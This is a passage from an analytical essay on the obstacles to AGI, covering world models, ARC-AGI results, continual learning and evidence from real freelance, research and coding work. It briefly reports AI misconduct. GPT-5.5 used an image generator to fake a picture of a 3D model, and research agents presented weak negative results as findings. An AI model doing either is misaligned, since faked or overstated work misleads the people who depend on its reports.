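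Brooks's hardest case is Waymo. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Passengers in several cities would say they already have one. Brooks labels Waymo "hemming and hawing", his term for results that look like an early success but aren't what companies had promised, because people still help its cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers close doors that passengers left open.

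A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports Brooks's argument, even though the argument sounds like an excuse. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and some sent requests for human confirmation before crossing. Waymo admitted that the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars stood still and added to the congestion. Cars that needed no human advice wouldn't have had that problem. Brooks says the number to watch is the rate of human intervention, which would be a much better test than whether the front seat is empty. He also agreed to count Waymo's assisted cars towards his prediction about 50 cities, which made that prediction more likely to fail.

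His newer predictions, for the ten years to 2036, will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, even if it improves markedly.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A system with a world model can plan by predicting the results of different actions before it takes one. It also needs to plan at several levels of detail. In LeCun's usual example, a traveller going from New York to Paris decides to fly, then works out how to get to the airport, then how to get a taxi, and doesn't plan the muscle movements for standing up until it is time to stand.

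LeCun has two main reasons for thinking that text won't provide this, and one is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text that a very large language model learns from, which comes from most of the public internet. The comparison is rough, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and most of those bytes add nothing new. Children born blind also grow up with perfectly good general intelligence.

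His other argument concerns the way language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and these errors are independent, then

chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Current models do far better than this on long tasks, because they often notice a mistake and go back. The formula is fine, but its assumption that errors are permanent has turned out to be wrong for many tasks. It may still hold where nothing tells the model that it has made a mistake. (The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had Lean to reject bad steps.)

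LeCun's most famous test comes from a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that if you push a table with an object on it, the object moves too, and that no text explains this because everyone knows it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly predicting that the object would move. They could have learned the answer from discussion of the interview, but they also answer new variations of the question, so LeCun was probably wrong that text leaves out this kind of knowledge.

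IntPhys 2, a set of videos from Meta, is a tougher test, and the best models of 2025 did little better than chance on it. In some videos, an object vanishes behind a screen or passes through something solid. People find these very easy to judge. LeCun's case would be stronger if his preferred design had done well on such tests, but V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that follows his ideas closely and learns by predicting missing parts of video, also fell well short of people on the physics tests Meta published with it.

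Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are awkward for LeCun. ARC Prize says the test required AI to build causal world models efficiently and that Astra "clears this bar". Astra's notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and what steps to take, in order. In another harness, where Astra could write code, it built a maze solver for one game and then added modules for combat and moving guards. LeCun could fairly reply that a simple grid game has very little in common with a video of a kitchen.

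The term "world model" is part of the trouble. Brooks complains that everyone who uses it defines it in whatever way is convenient. He thinks it is "wacky" to spend millions having AI learn a world model from video games, because the games' code already contains one.

Marcus, however, welcomed the notes. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs world models made of explicit symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product now builds them, though he said nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. If he was right that AI needs them, developers have at least begun to overcome an obstacle to AGI, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner than his other arguments suggest.

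### What happened to the obstacles

The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, plus one case described after the table.

| Obstacle | Named by | Test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a new rule from a few examples | Chollet, 2019 | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | 98% and about 85% | Tests passed; overcome for grid puzzles |
| Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it | ARC Prize, 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | Only the test passed, and only with the adapter |
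| Symbolic world models | Marcus, from the late 2010s | None agreed | Astra builds them in games | Partly overcome |
| Physical common sense from text | LeCun, 2022 | The object on the table | Chatbots answer correctly | Test passed; probably overcome in words |
| Physical common sense from video | LeCun and Meta, by 2025 | IntPhys 2 | Near chance in 2025 | Open |
| Combining details correctly in a picture | Vitor, 2022 | Five image prompts | Passed in 2025 | Overcome for simple scenes |
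| Getting around an ordinary home | Brooks, 2018 | A laboratory demonstration | None by summer 2026 | Open |

A bet about image generators shows how these disputes usually go. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks require true intelligence. A reader called Vitor thought that making image generators follow detailed instructions was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as AGI itself. Alexander bet against him on five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth. Alexander claimed victory after three months but withdrew the claim when readers disputed his grading. He won in 2025, with an image generator that few people think was an AGI.

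### Moved goals and poor proxies

People impressed by such results say that critics keep changing the standard. They can quote Chollet, who wrote in 2019 that a program able to solve ARC at human level could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from demonstrations alone. By January 2025, shortly after o3's result, he was stressing that ARC was not a test for AGI.

Critics answer that the test was only ever a stand-in for an ability that is hard to measure directly. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, add that it was the enthusiasts who moved the goal. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that calling a system AGI because it does well on a fixed set of benchmarks replaces that definition with an easier standard.

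Passing a test is stronger evidence that a system has overcome an obstacle if systems that haven't overcome it rarely pass. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers have overcome some obstacle, and that a system that has overcome it would pass the test 95% of the time. If the critic thinks a system that hasn't overcome it would pass 5% of the time, a pass should raise their estimate from 30% to 89%. If they think such a system would pass 60% of the time, a pass should raise their estimate only to 40%.

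A critic moves the goalposts when the probability they imply rises from 5% before the result to 60% after it, though they have learned nothing about how the system passed. Recording that probability beforehand would settle most such accusations, but hardly anyone does. ARC Prize's warning at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to doing so.

Evidence about how the system passed can be a good reason to raise the number afterwards. For example, word associations gave away the answers to some of the Winograd schemas. Nobody has found a similar shortcut in Astra's games. Its visible notes contain correct rules for how the games work, which is some evidence that it didn't use a shortcut, but the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves can't be inspected.

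The best evidence of whether a test measures an ability comes from giving the same system a new test of that ability. If o3 had learned to find rules in general, it should have found ARC-AGI-2 harder than ARC-AGI-1 only to the extent that people did. Human averages were somewhat lower on ARC-AGI-2, but o3's score fell from 76% to 4%, which strongly supports the view that ARC-AGI-1 was a poor proxy for general rule-finding. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, models that had done well on the earlier grid puzzles scored under 1%, which seemed to be another case of the same problem.

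Test designers choose tasks that current models fail, which partly explains why models score very low when a test launches. Someone who searched for puzzles that most adults find easy and one particular adult finds impossible would probably find some, but that wouldn't show that this adult lacks general intelligence. A fairer experiment would finalize the new tasks using only human results, before anyone had tried them on a model.

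Chollet has proposed a stopping rule that partly answers this. After o3's result, he said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. No single test can satisfy this rule, so he doesn't have to concede that AGI has arrived when a model passes one. But his position could still weaken if designers found it increasingly hard to come up with such tasks and models learned to do each new one within months.

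Alberto says in the newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra* that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. The most informative result will be Astra's score on it without further training. A score near the human level would be good evidence that Astra had acquired the general ability and that critics who called ARC-AGI-3 a poor proxy were mistaken. A score near zero would support those critics, but only to the extent that ARC Prize chose the tasks without first checking what Astra couldn't do.

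## Continual learning as the remaining obstacle

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system's release. It has no agreed test like Chollet's puzzles, but its absence is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on the ten-ability checklist. Researchers name it more often than any other obstacle to AGI, though they disagree about how hard it is to achieve, and some doubt that AGI needs it.

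### An assistant corrected every day for a month

Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to draft replies to tenants, and the manager tells it never to promise a repair date before the contractor has confirmed one. Her correction goes into the context window, and the model follows it for the rest of the session. But the model's weights don't change, so the correction is lost when the session ends unless other software has saved it.

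After four weeks she has made 100 corrections. If each takes 1,000 tokens, including the draft and her reasons, they would all fit in a context window of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a 300-page book. But many of the corrections make sense only alongside the leases, emails and repair records they refer to. At 150,000 tokens a day, those documents add up to 3 million tokens in a month. The largest context windows held one or two million in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

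The agency's supplier could update the weights every night instead. But a neural network stores everything it knows in the same weights, so changing them to add something new can overwrite something old. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models. The brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and mostly apart from one another, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

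Developers can reduce the forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, but somebody has to prepare the mixture and check the result. Developers also have a good reason to keep the weights fixed, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from everyone who talked to it.

### Why Patel, Karpathy and Sutskever expect a wait

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, popularized the argument that AGI will arrive later because models lack continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy his transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He was more bothered that the rating never improved. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never touched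 the instrument.

Short trials can easily miss this problem. Suppose the letting agency's model makes 25 mistakes every week. A new employee makes 50 in her first week, 30 in her second, 20 in her third, and 10 every week after that. Over four weeks the model does slightly better, with 100 mistakes to her 110. Over six months it makes 650 and she makes 330.

Patel noticed that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones became good, but by the following session it had lost his style. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

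In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. He points out that they pay for elaborate practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job, and infers that the companies don't really expect them to. The inference is rather weak, because a company that expected a solution in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now.

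Patel's better evidence is a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher says it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so nobody will build a training pipeline for each.

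Andrej Karpathy considers the lack of continual learning one of several deficits in language models, along with weak computer use and a general lack of intelligence. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 interview with Patel, he compared the context window to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel said that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy thinks people move the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent step.

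Ilya Sutskever has a different diagnosis. In November 2025 he told Patel that people simply learn better than models do. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, partly because she has a reliable sense of how well she is doing and doesn't need a teacher to score each attempt. Evolution may explain this for driving, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement. It can't have prepared anyone for programming, which people also learn from few examples, so he suspects that the brain uses some better general principle of learning. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them. (His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, so he has a large stake in being right.)

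If Sutskever is right, the model would have to store the manager's corrections and also learn as much from each one as a new employee does. He therefore imagines the first superintelligence as an eager, very gifted 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn a profession.

### Byrnes's argument against learning by imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a language model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people. Language models get most of their ability by imitation, since they learn to predict text that people wrote, and some researchers expect a big enough model to learn continually in the same way. Byrnes objects that a person's brain changes as she learns over weeks or months, while the model that imitates her has fixed weights. The model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of small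 changes using only temporary activity inside the network.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed. It is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that it will fail. The concepts build on each other, so a reader can't make sense of eigenvectors before understanding matrix multiplication, but a network has only a fixed number of steps, one per layer, to produce each token. A student who reaches chapter six already finds chapter one easy, whereas the model, he says, has to work out chapter one from scratch for every token.

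One commenter replied that the model can write notes as it goes. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the total number of steps has no fixed limit, and what the model has computed about earlier text can substitute for changes to its weights. Training could also reward it for writing explanations it can easily use later. Byrnes answered that notes only give the model one more textbook. They agreed that current models would fail at the linear algebra task but disagreed about whether larger ones would too, which nobody has tested.

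Byrnes's argument is narrower than its title may suggest. He allows that a system that gathers its own data and repeatedly retrains the weights might work, although it would then be learning from the training program rather than from imitation. His argument also applies mainly to learning whole new systems of concepts. The letting agency's rules are new to the model, but they are about tenants, contractors and dates, which are concepts it has already learned. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a language model could found a new branch of mathematics than that it could keep an office job.

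### Whether AGI needs it

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI companies may not have to solve this problem. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and a context of a million tokens can hold what would take a person days to learn. He thought these might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He gave the example of programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while the model reads the code into its context and starts work.

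Patel objected that code is an unusually complete written record and most jobs don't have one. At the letting agency, for example, nobody has written down why the manager treats one contractor differently from the rest. The Riemann Hypothesis proof fits his objection because, although it was far too long for a context window, the Lean files recorded every step. Amodei replied that in programming, a model still gets from its context everything a person would have to learn on the job. When Patel asked about video editors earlier in the interview, Amodei said that a model with full control of a computer could study past edits, read what viewers say and question the staff. A model working this way could rebuild its knowledge of the job whenever it needed to.

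Patel's own experience gives Amodei's view some support. By February he rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips, up from the five he had given them for similar tasks eight months earlier. If a better model comes out every few months, a company can get steady improvement without any model learning on the job, though the models would still not learn what a particular manager wants.

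In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi argues that AI could transform work without human-like learning, because firms would reorganise jobs around what models do well. He grants that Patel put a lot of work into his tools, but thinks it is tiny compared with what could be done, and points out that training a person can take years. He also discusses a coding assistant that undid an improvement because a summary had left out the reason for it, and suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code.

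Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that continual learning matters but expects AI to help develop it. He thinks that once AI can do the programming at an AI company, research will speed up so much that an advance that seems due in 2032 could arrive within months. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. Kokotajlo's argument works only if research depends less on learning from experience than other jobs do. The reply to Byrnes gives some reason to think so, since AI research already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to find.

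Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, took the point further in a comment on Patel's June essay. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations and that near-future training runs will use 10^27, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners. On that view, human-level continual learning could arrive after AGI, at least if AGI is defined by what a system accomplishes.

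### Four ways to keep a correction

The simplest method is to store notes outside the model. Software saves the manager's rule about repair dates, searches its files when a new email arrives and puts the best matches into the context window. When a long session fills the window, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its written notes, which shows how much information notes can lose. Notes fail when the search misses the relevant one, when they leave out the reason for a rule, or when nobody can put the skill into words. Better note-keeping can still fit longer tasks into the window. Context-Folding, for example, trains a model to handle each subtask separately and keep only a short summary, which cuts the text it needs at any moment to about a tenth.

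With a longer context window, a model doesn't have to choose what to save. Amodei calls lengthening the window an engineering problem, and says models do badly with long contexts partly because companies train them on shorter ones. But at Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, the agency's 3 million tokens would take up almost a terabyte of fast memory for one customer, although newer designs need less.

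Forgetting can also happen inside the context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which Google researchers had models learn two rarely written languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. The models forgot the first language when the researchers introduced the second.

Training during use changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. Google's Titans design, published at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network to a main model whose weights stay frozen. When the input differs from what the memory network predicted, the network adjusts its weights to store the unexpected information, and older contents gradually fade. After extra training for the task, Titans correctly answered more than 90% of questions whose relevant facts were scattered through a million tokens of text.

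The same researchers' next design, Hope (2025), has layers that update at different speeds, so fast layers can learn new material while slow ones retain the old. In the two-language test, a version with three speeds scored nearly as well on the first language as if it had never been taught the second. But the largest model the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

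Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still had to supply neatly packaged data, and the tests didn't measure whether the model could acquire skills in real settings. Cost is another problem, because a company normally saves money by serving many customers at once with one set of weights, and it loses most of that saving if each customer has different weights.

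*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method closer to Karpathy's idea of sleep. It uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. The student writes a response, and training adjusts its predictions on that text to match the teacher's. This moves what the demonstration taught from the context into the weights. The manager's corrected letters could serve as demonstrations, but a remark such as "this sounds cold" would be harder to use.

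Sparse updates limit the damage by changing very few weights. The most common version, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. It works for modest adjustments, such as a house style, but not for large new skills. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces the extra weights at once, without the usual training. Byrnes liked the idea but said it wasn't continual learning in his sense.

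Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model has a large bank of memory slots, and they updated only the slots that a new fact activated strongly and older material rarely used. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they used LoRA and 89% when they retrained all the weights. This is a big improvement, but an 11% loss after every batch of facts would soon add up, and facts are much easier to store than a manager's judgement.

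### The dates, and what happened in 2026

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that could replace an employee or intern | About 2035 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
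| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Roughly 2031 to 2036 |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, by January 2026 | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A single model that learns on the job | "Good chance" by early 2028 |

None of these dates comes from a calculation. Karpathy said his was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and that the problems felt solvable but difficult. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying AGI was at least a decade away, which is more pessimistic than his own words, "it just feels like a decade to me". Amodei was more certain about the longer term, and gave at least a 95% chance that his "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years.

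Patel also expected AGI in "the next decade or two", which leaves room for other obstacles. He predicts that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning, and that he will then be saying AGI needs several other things. He thinks this is reasonable, because AI has already acquired abilities he once thought would be enough, such as reasoning, and most office work still isn't automated. But it makes his position hard to refute, and if he expects to name new obstacles after continual learning, he can't use progress on continual learning to predict when AGI will arrive.

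Douglas's prediction for 2026 has probably failed. Tom's Guide still listed continual learning as unsolved in October. The year's clearest gain, Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, came from preserving more of the model's reasoning between steps, without changing its weights. This evidence is indirect, and a company could have a better method that it hasn't released. Patel forecast that companies would release something they *called* continual learning in 2026, which is much easier. Memory features that summarise a user's past conversations were already common when the year began, and they don't change the weights either.

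One failed prediction is weak evidence about 2028. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suspects that this limit will hold until someone finds a "magic trick", as happened with reasoning. Alexander's argument about new paradigms also allows for a sudden advance. Patel expects gradual progress. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its context, and researchers have been improving that ability ever since. If continual learning develops the same way, forecasters will be able to plot it like any other milestone.

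### What would count as a solution

Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so people could argue indefinitely about whether his prediction came true. Liu's more specific standard requires a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without losing what it knew. Patel's more practical test is whether an AI video editor understands his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

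A fair test could give a model and several new employees the same job for six months, with the same ordinary feedback from a manager and no engineer preparing data for the model. At the end, they would all work on new cases that depend on the earlier corrections without repeating them. The model would pass if its mistakes had fallen about as much as the employees' had, it still did unrelated tasks as well as before, and the result held across many kinds of job. An untouched copy of the model should also do the final cases, to show how much of the performance was there from the start.

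Such a test shouldn't specify where the learning is stored. Byrnes expects that only changes to the weights will suffice, while Amodei thinks long contexts may be enough. Either result would be informative. If a model with fixed weights and good notes passed, continual learning in Byrnes's sense would still be unsolved, but it would no longer be a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

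## Passing a test and doing the job

Researchers have tested AI systems on work that clients once paid for, and have counted what developers produce after adopting AI. Nobody has yet given a model and a group of new employees the same job for six months. The results so far usually look worse than benchmark scores. A forecaster who wants to use this gap to judge how much work remains before AGI needs to know what causes it.

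Suppose the letting agency's model writes letters as well as an experienced employee, yet the agency answers tenants no faster than before. The model may lack an ability that the writing test didn't cover, such as noticing which complaints could end in court. Or the model may be fine, but letters pile up because the manager insists on reading each one. Or tenants may be getting better answers while the agency counts only how many letters it sends.

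Only a missing ability supports the view that a hard problem remains unsolved, and only if better models keep failing in the same way. If the manager is the limiting factor, AI will affect the economy later than its abilities suggest, but that is little evidence about when AGI will exist. If the agency is counting the wrong thing, there may be no shortfall.

### Projects that clients had paid for

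In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) test AI on freelance work. They collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of checking. The projects range from architecture and animation to audio editing and data analysis, and each includes the brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

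Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Those six were worth $1,720 out of about $144,000. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that changed appearance from one view to the next.

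| When | Best model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The figures up to July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the Opus 5.5 figure comes from the Center's partner, Scale Labs. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, gives the latest score and reports the Center's claim that the score doubles every three months.

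A percentage can't keep doubling for long, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds rose about 27-fold in twelve and a half months, doubling about every 2.6 months. At that pace the best model would pass 90% in about ten months. That is probably too fast, because six successes are too few for a reliable starting point and the testers also improved the set-up, which by July gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts. The model itself still matters a lot. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same round of testing, though it had three times the budget.

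The test involved no colleagues or company rules, so they can't explain the failures. The measure misses some benefit, since it counts a logo that a designer could fix in ten minutes as a failure. But most of the early failures came from a lack of ability, and many agents couldn't check their own visual work. The Center for AI Safety ran into the same weakness when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one floor plan, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake the picture of its 3D model. To catch that, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software, which AI agents are also bad at using.

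The score then rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, apparently without any model learning on the job. For this kind of work, the weakness therefore behaved more like a series of milestones than the obstacle to most design work that a sceptic could reasonably have seen in late 2025. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found broad, gradual progress. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, though, so it couldn't have detected a missing ability that makes a task impossible.

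Models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the time a human needed for a project increases. Models still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't use project length to work out which projects models will learn to do last.

Even an AI that scored 100% would be untested on a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and their projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. Learning on the job matters most in the excluded work, so someone who thinks continual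 learning is the last obstacle to AGI could accept a perfect score without changing their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Epoch AI has tried to test some of what is missing by using its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to find the context it needs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models, nor any of four others, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Both results are compatible with rapid progress, but a manager who has to find and repair the third of the work that is wrong may not save much time.

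### Research questions with no score to improve

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, such as a model's speed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a target. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded its paper as conference reviewers would.

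The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed directions much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented those weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Each finished with hours to spare and more than half its budget unspent.

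So neither a shortage of time or money nor any organisation was holding the agents back. The grading could have been unfair, since the authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also very noisy. NeurIPS once found that a repeat of its review process would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. But these scores were far from the borderline, and the AI reviewers had already raised many of the same complaints.

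Rejection understates an agent's usefulness, because a rejected paper can include engineering that a human researcher could have used. Agents that can't publish a paper alone may still speed up a laboratory considerably (METR estimates roughly 1.9 times at Anthropic).

The best explanation is still that the agents lacked an ability, which seems to have been judgement about which results were worth pursuing and when a question had been answered. This is better evidence than the freelance projects for the view that the remaining problem is hard, because Kirgis and colleagues could infer so little about the agents' success at research from their success at engineering. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred.

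But two research questions are a tiny sample, and Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model. It completed 8.3% of the freelance projects, about a fifth of Fable 5.2's score. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. If the authors start accepting the results within a year or so, research judgement will look like another milestone.

Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes some newer evidence from biology, in Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. But Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. This is what one would expect if judgement were a separate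 problem that general progress barely affects. However, nobody scored judgement itself, so it could be improving slowly without anyone noticing.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Companies that adopt AI face limits that these experiments remove. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate", apparently an order to double output. Colleagues there normally review each code change (a pull request) before it becomes part of the product. As AI came to write about 90% of these changes, their number grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

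The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 changes before, 11 had no human reviewer. Later, over the same length of time, there were 310 changes, and about 99 had no human reviewer, a ninefold increase. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before but still couldn't keep up. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

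People seem to set the limit here, though part of it may come from an ability the AI lacks. AI-written changes were larger than others but were accepted at the same rate, so poor code probably wasn't the main cause of the queue. Overloaded reviewers may also have checked less carefully, which would inflate the acceptance rate. But people review code because some of it is wrong, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. If a model were reliable enough, the company could safely drop much of the review.

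*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total usage didn't grow.

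They blame a weak link. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and release it, and faster coding is a poor substitute for that effort. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if extra amounts of one are useless without more of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In the simplest standard formula with that elasticity,

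output = (*a* × *x*^(−3) + (1 − *a*) × *h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *x* and *h* are how many times the AI's part and the human part have grown, and *a* is the weight on the AI's part. If *x* is 2.8 (a rise of 180%) and people contribute the same as before, a weight of 0.57 gives the observed 30%. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 33%. But if people could also do their part twice as fast, releases would rise by about 130%. The numbers are only an illustration, since the real process has more than two parts. They show why a forecaster shouldn't take a small gain so far as a sign that the next one will be small.

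The results also depend partly on the measures used. An agent may save its work more often than a person does, which would exaggerate the 180% figure. Counting releases misses tools that a company builds for itself, and flat app usage is weak evidence about AI because people have limited time to spend on their phones.

None of this shows that AGI depends on solving a particular problem. Someone who thinks it does could answer that AI can't decide what to build, and that this is the unsolved problem. They may be right, but these data don't show whether a model is unable to do it or a company has never let one try.

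### Half a million lines in 11 days

The strongest case against a large gap between passing tests and doing the job is the rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. Sumner thought a small team would need a full year to do this by hand, with no other fixes or new features in the meantime. With Claude, it took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*.

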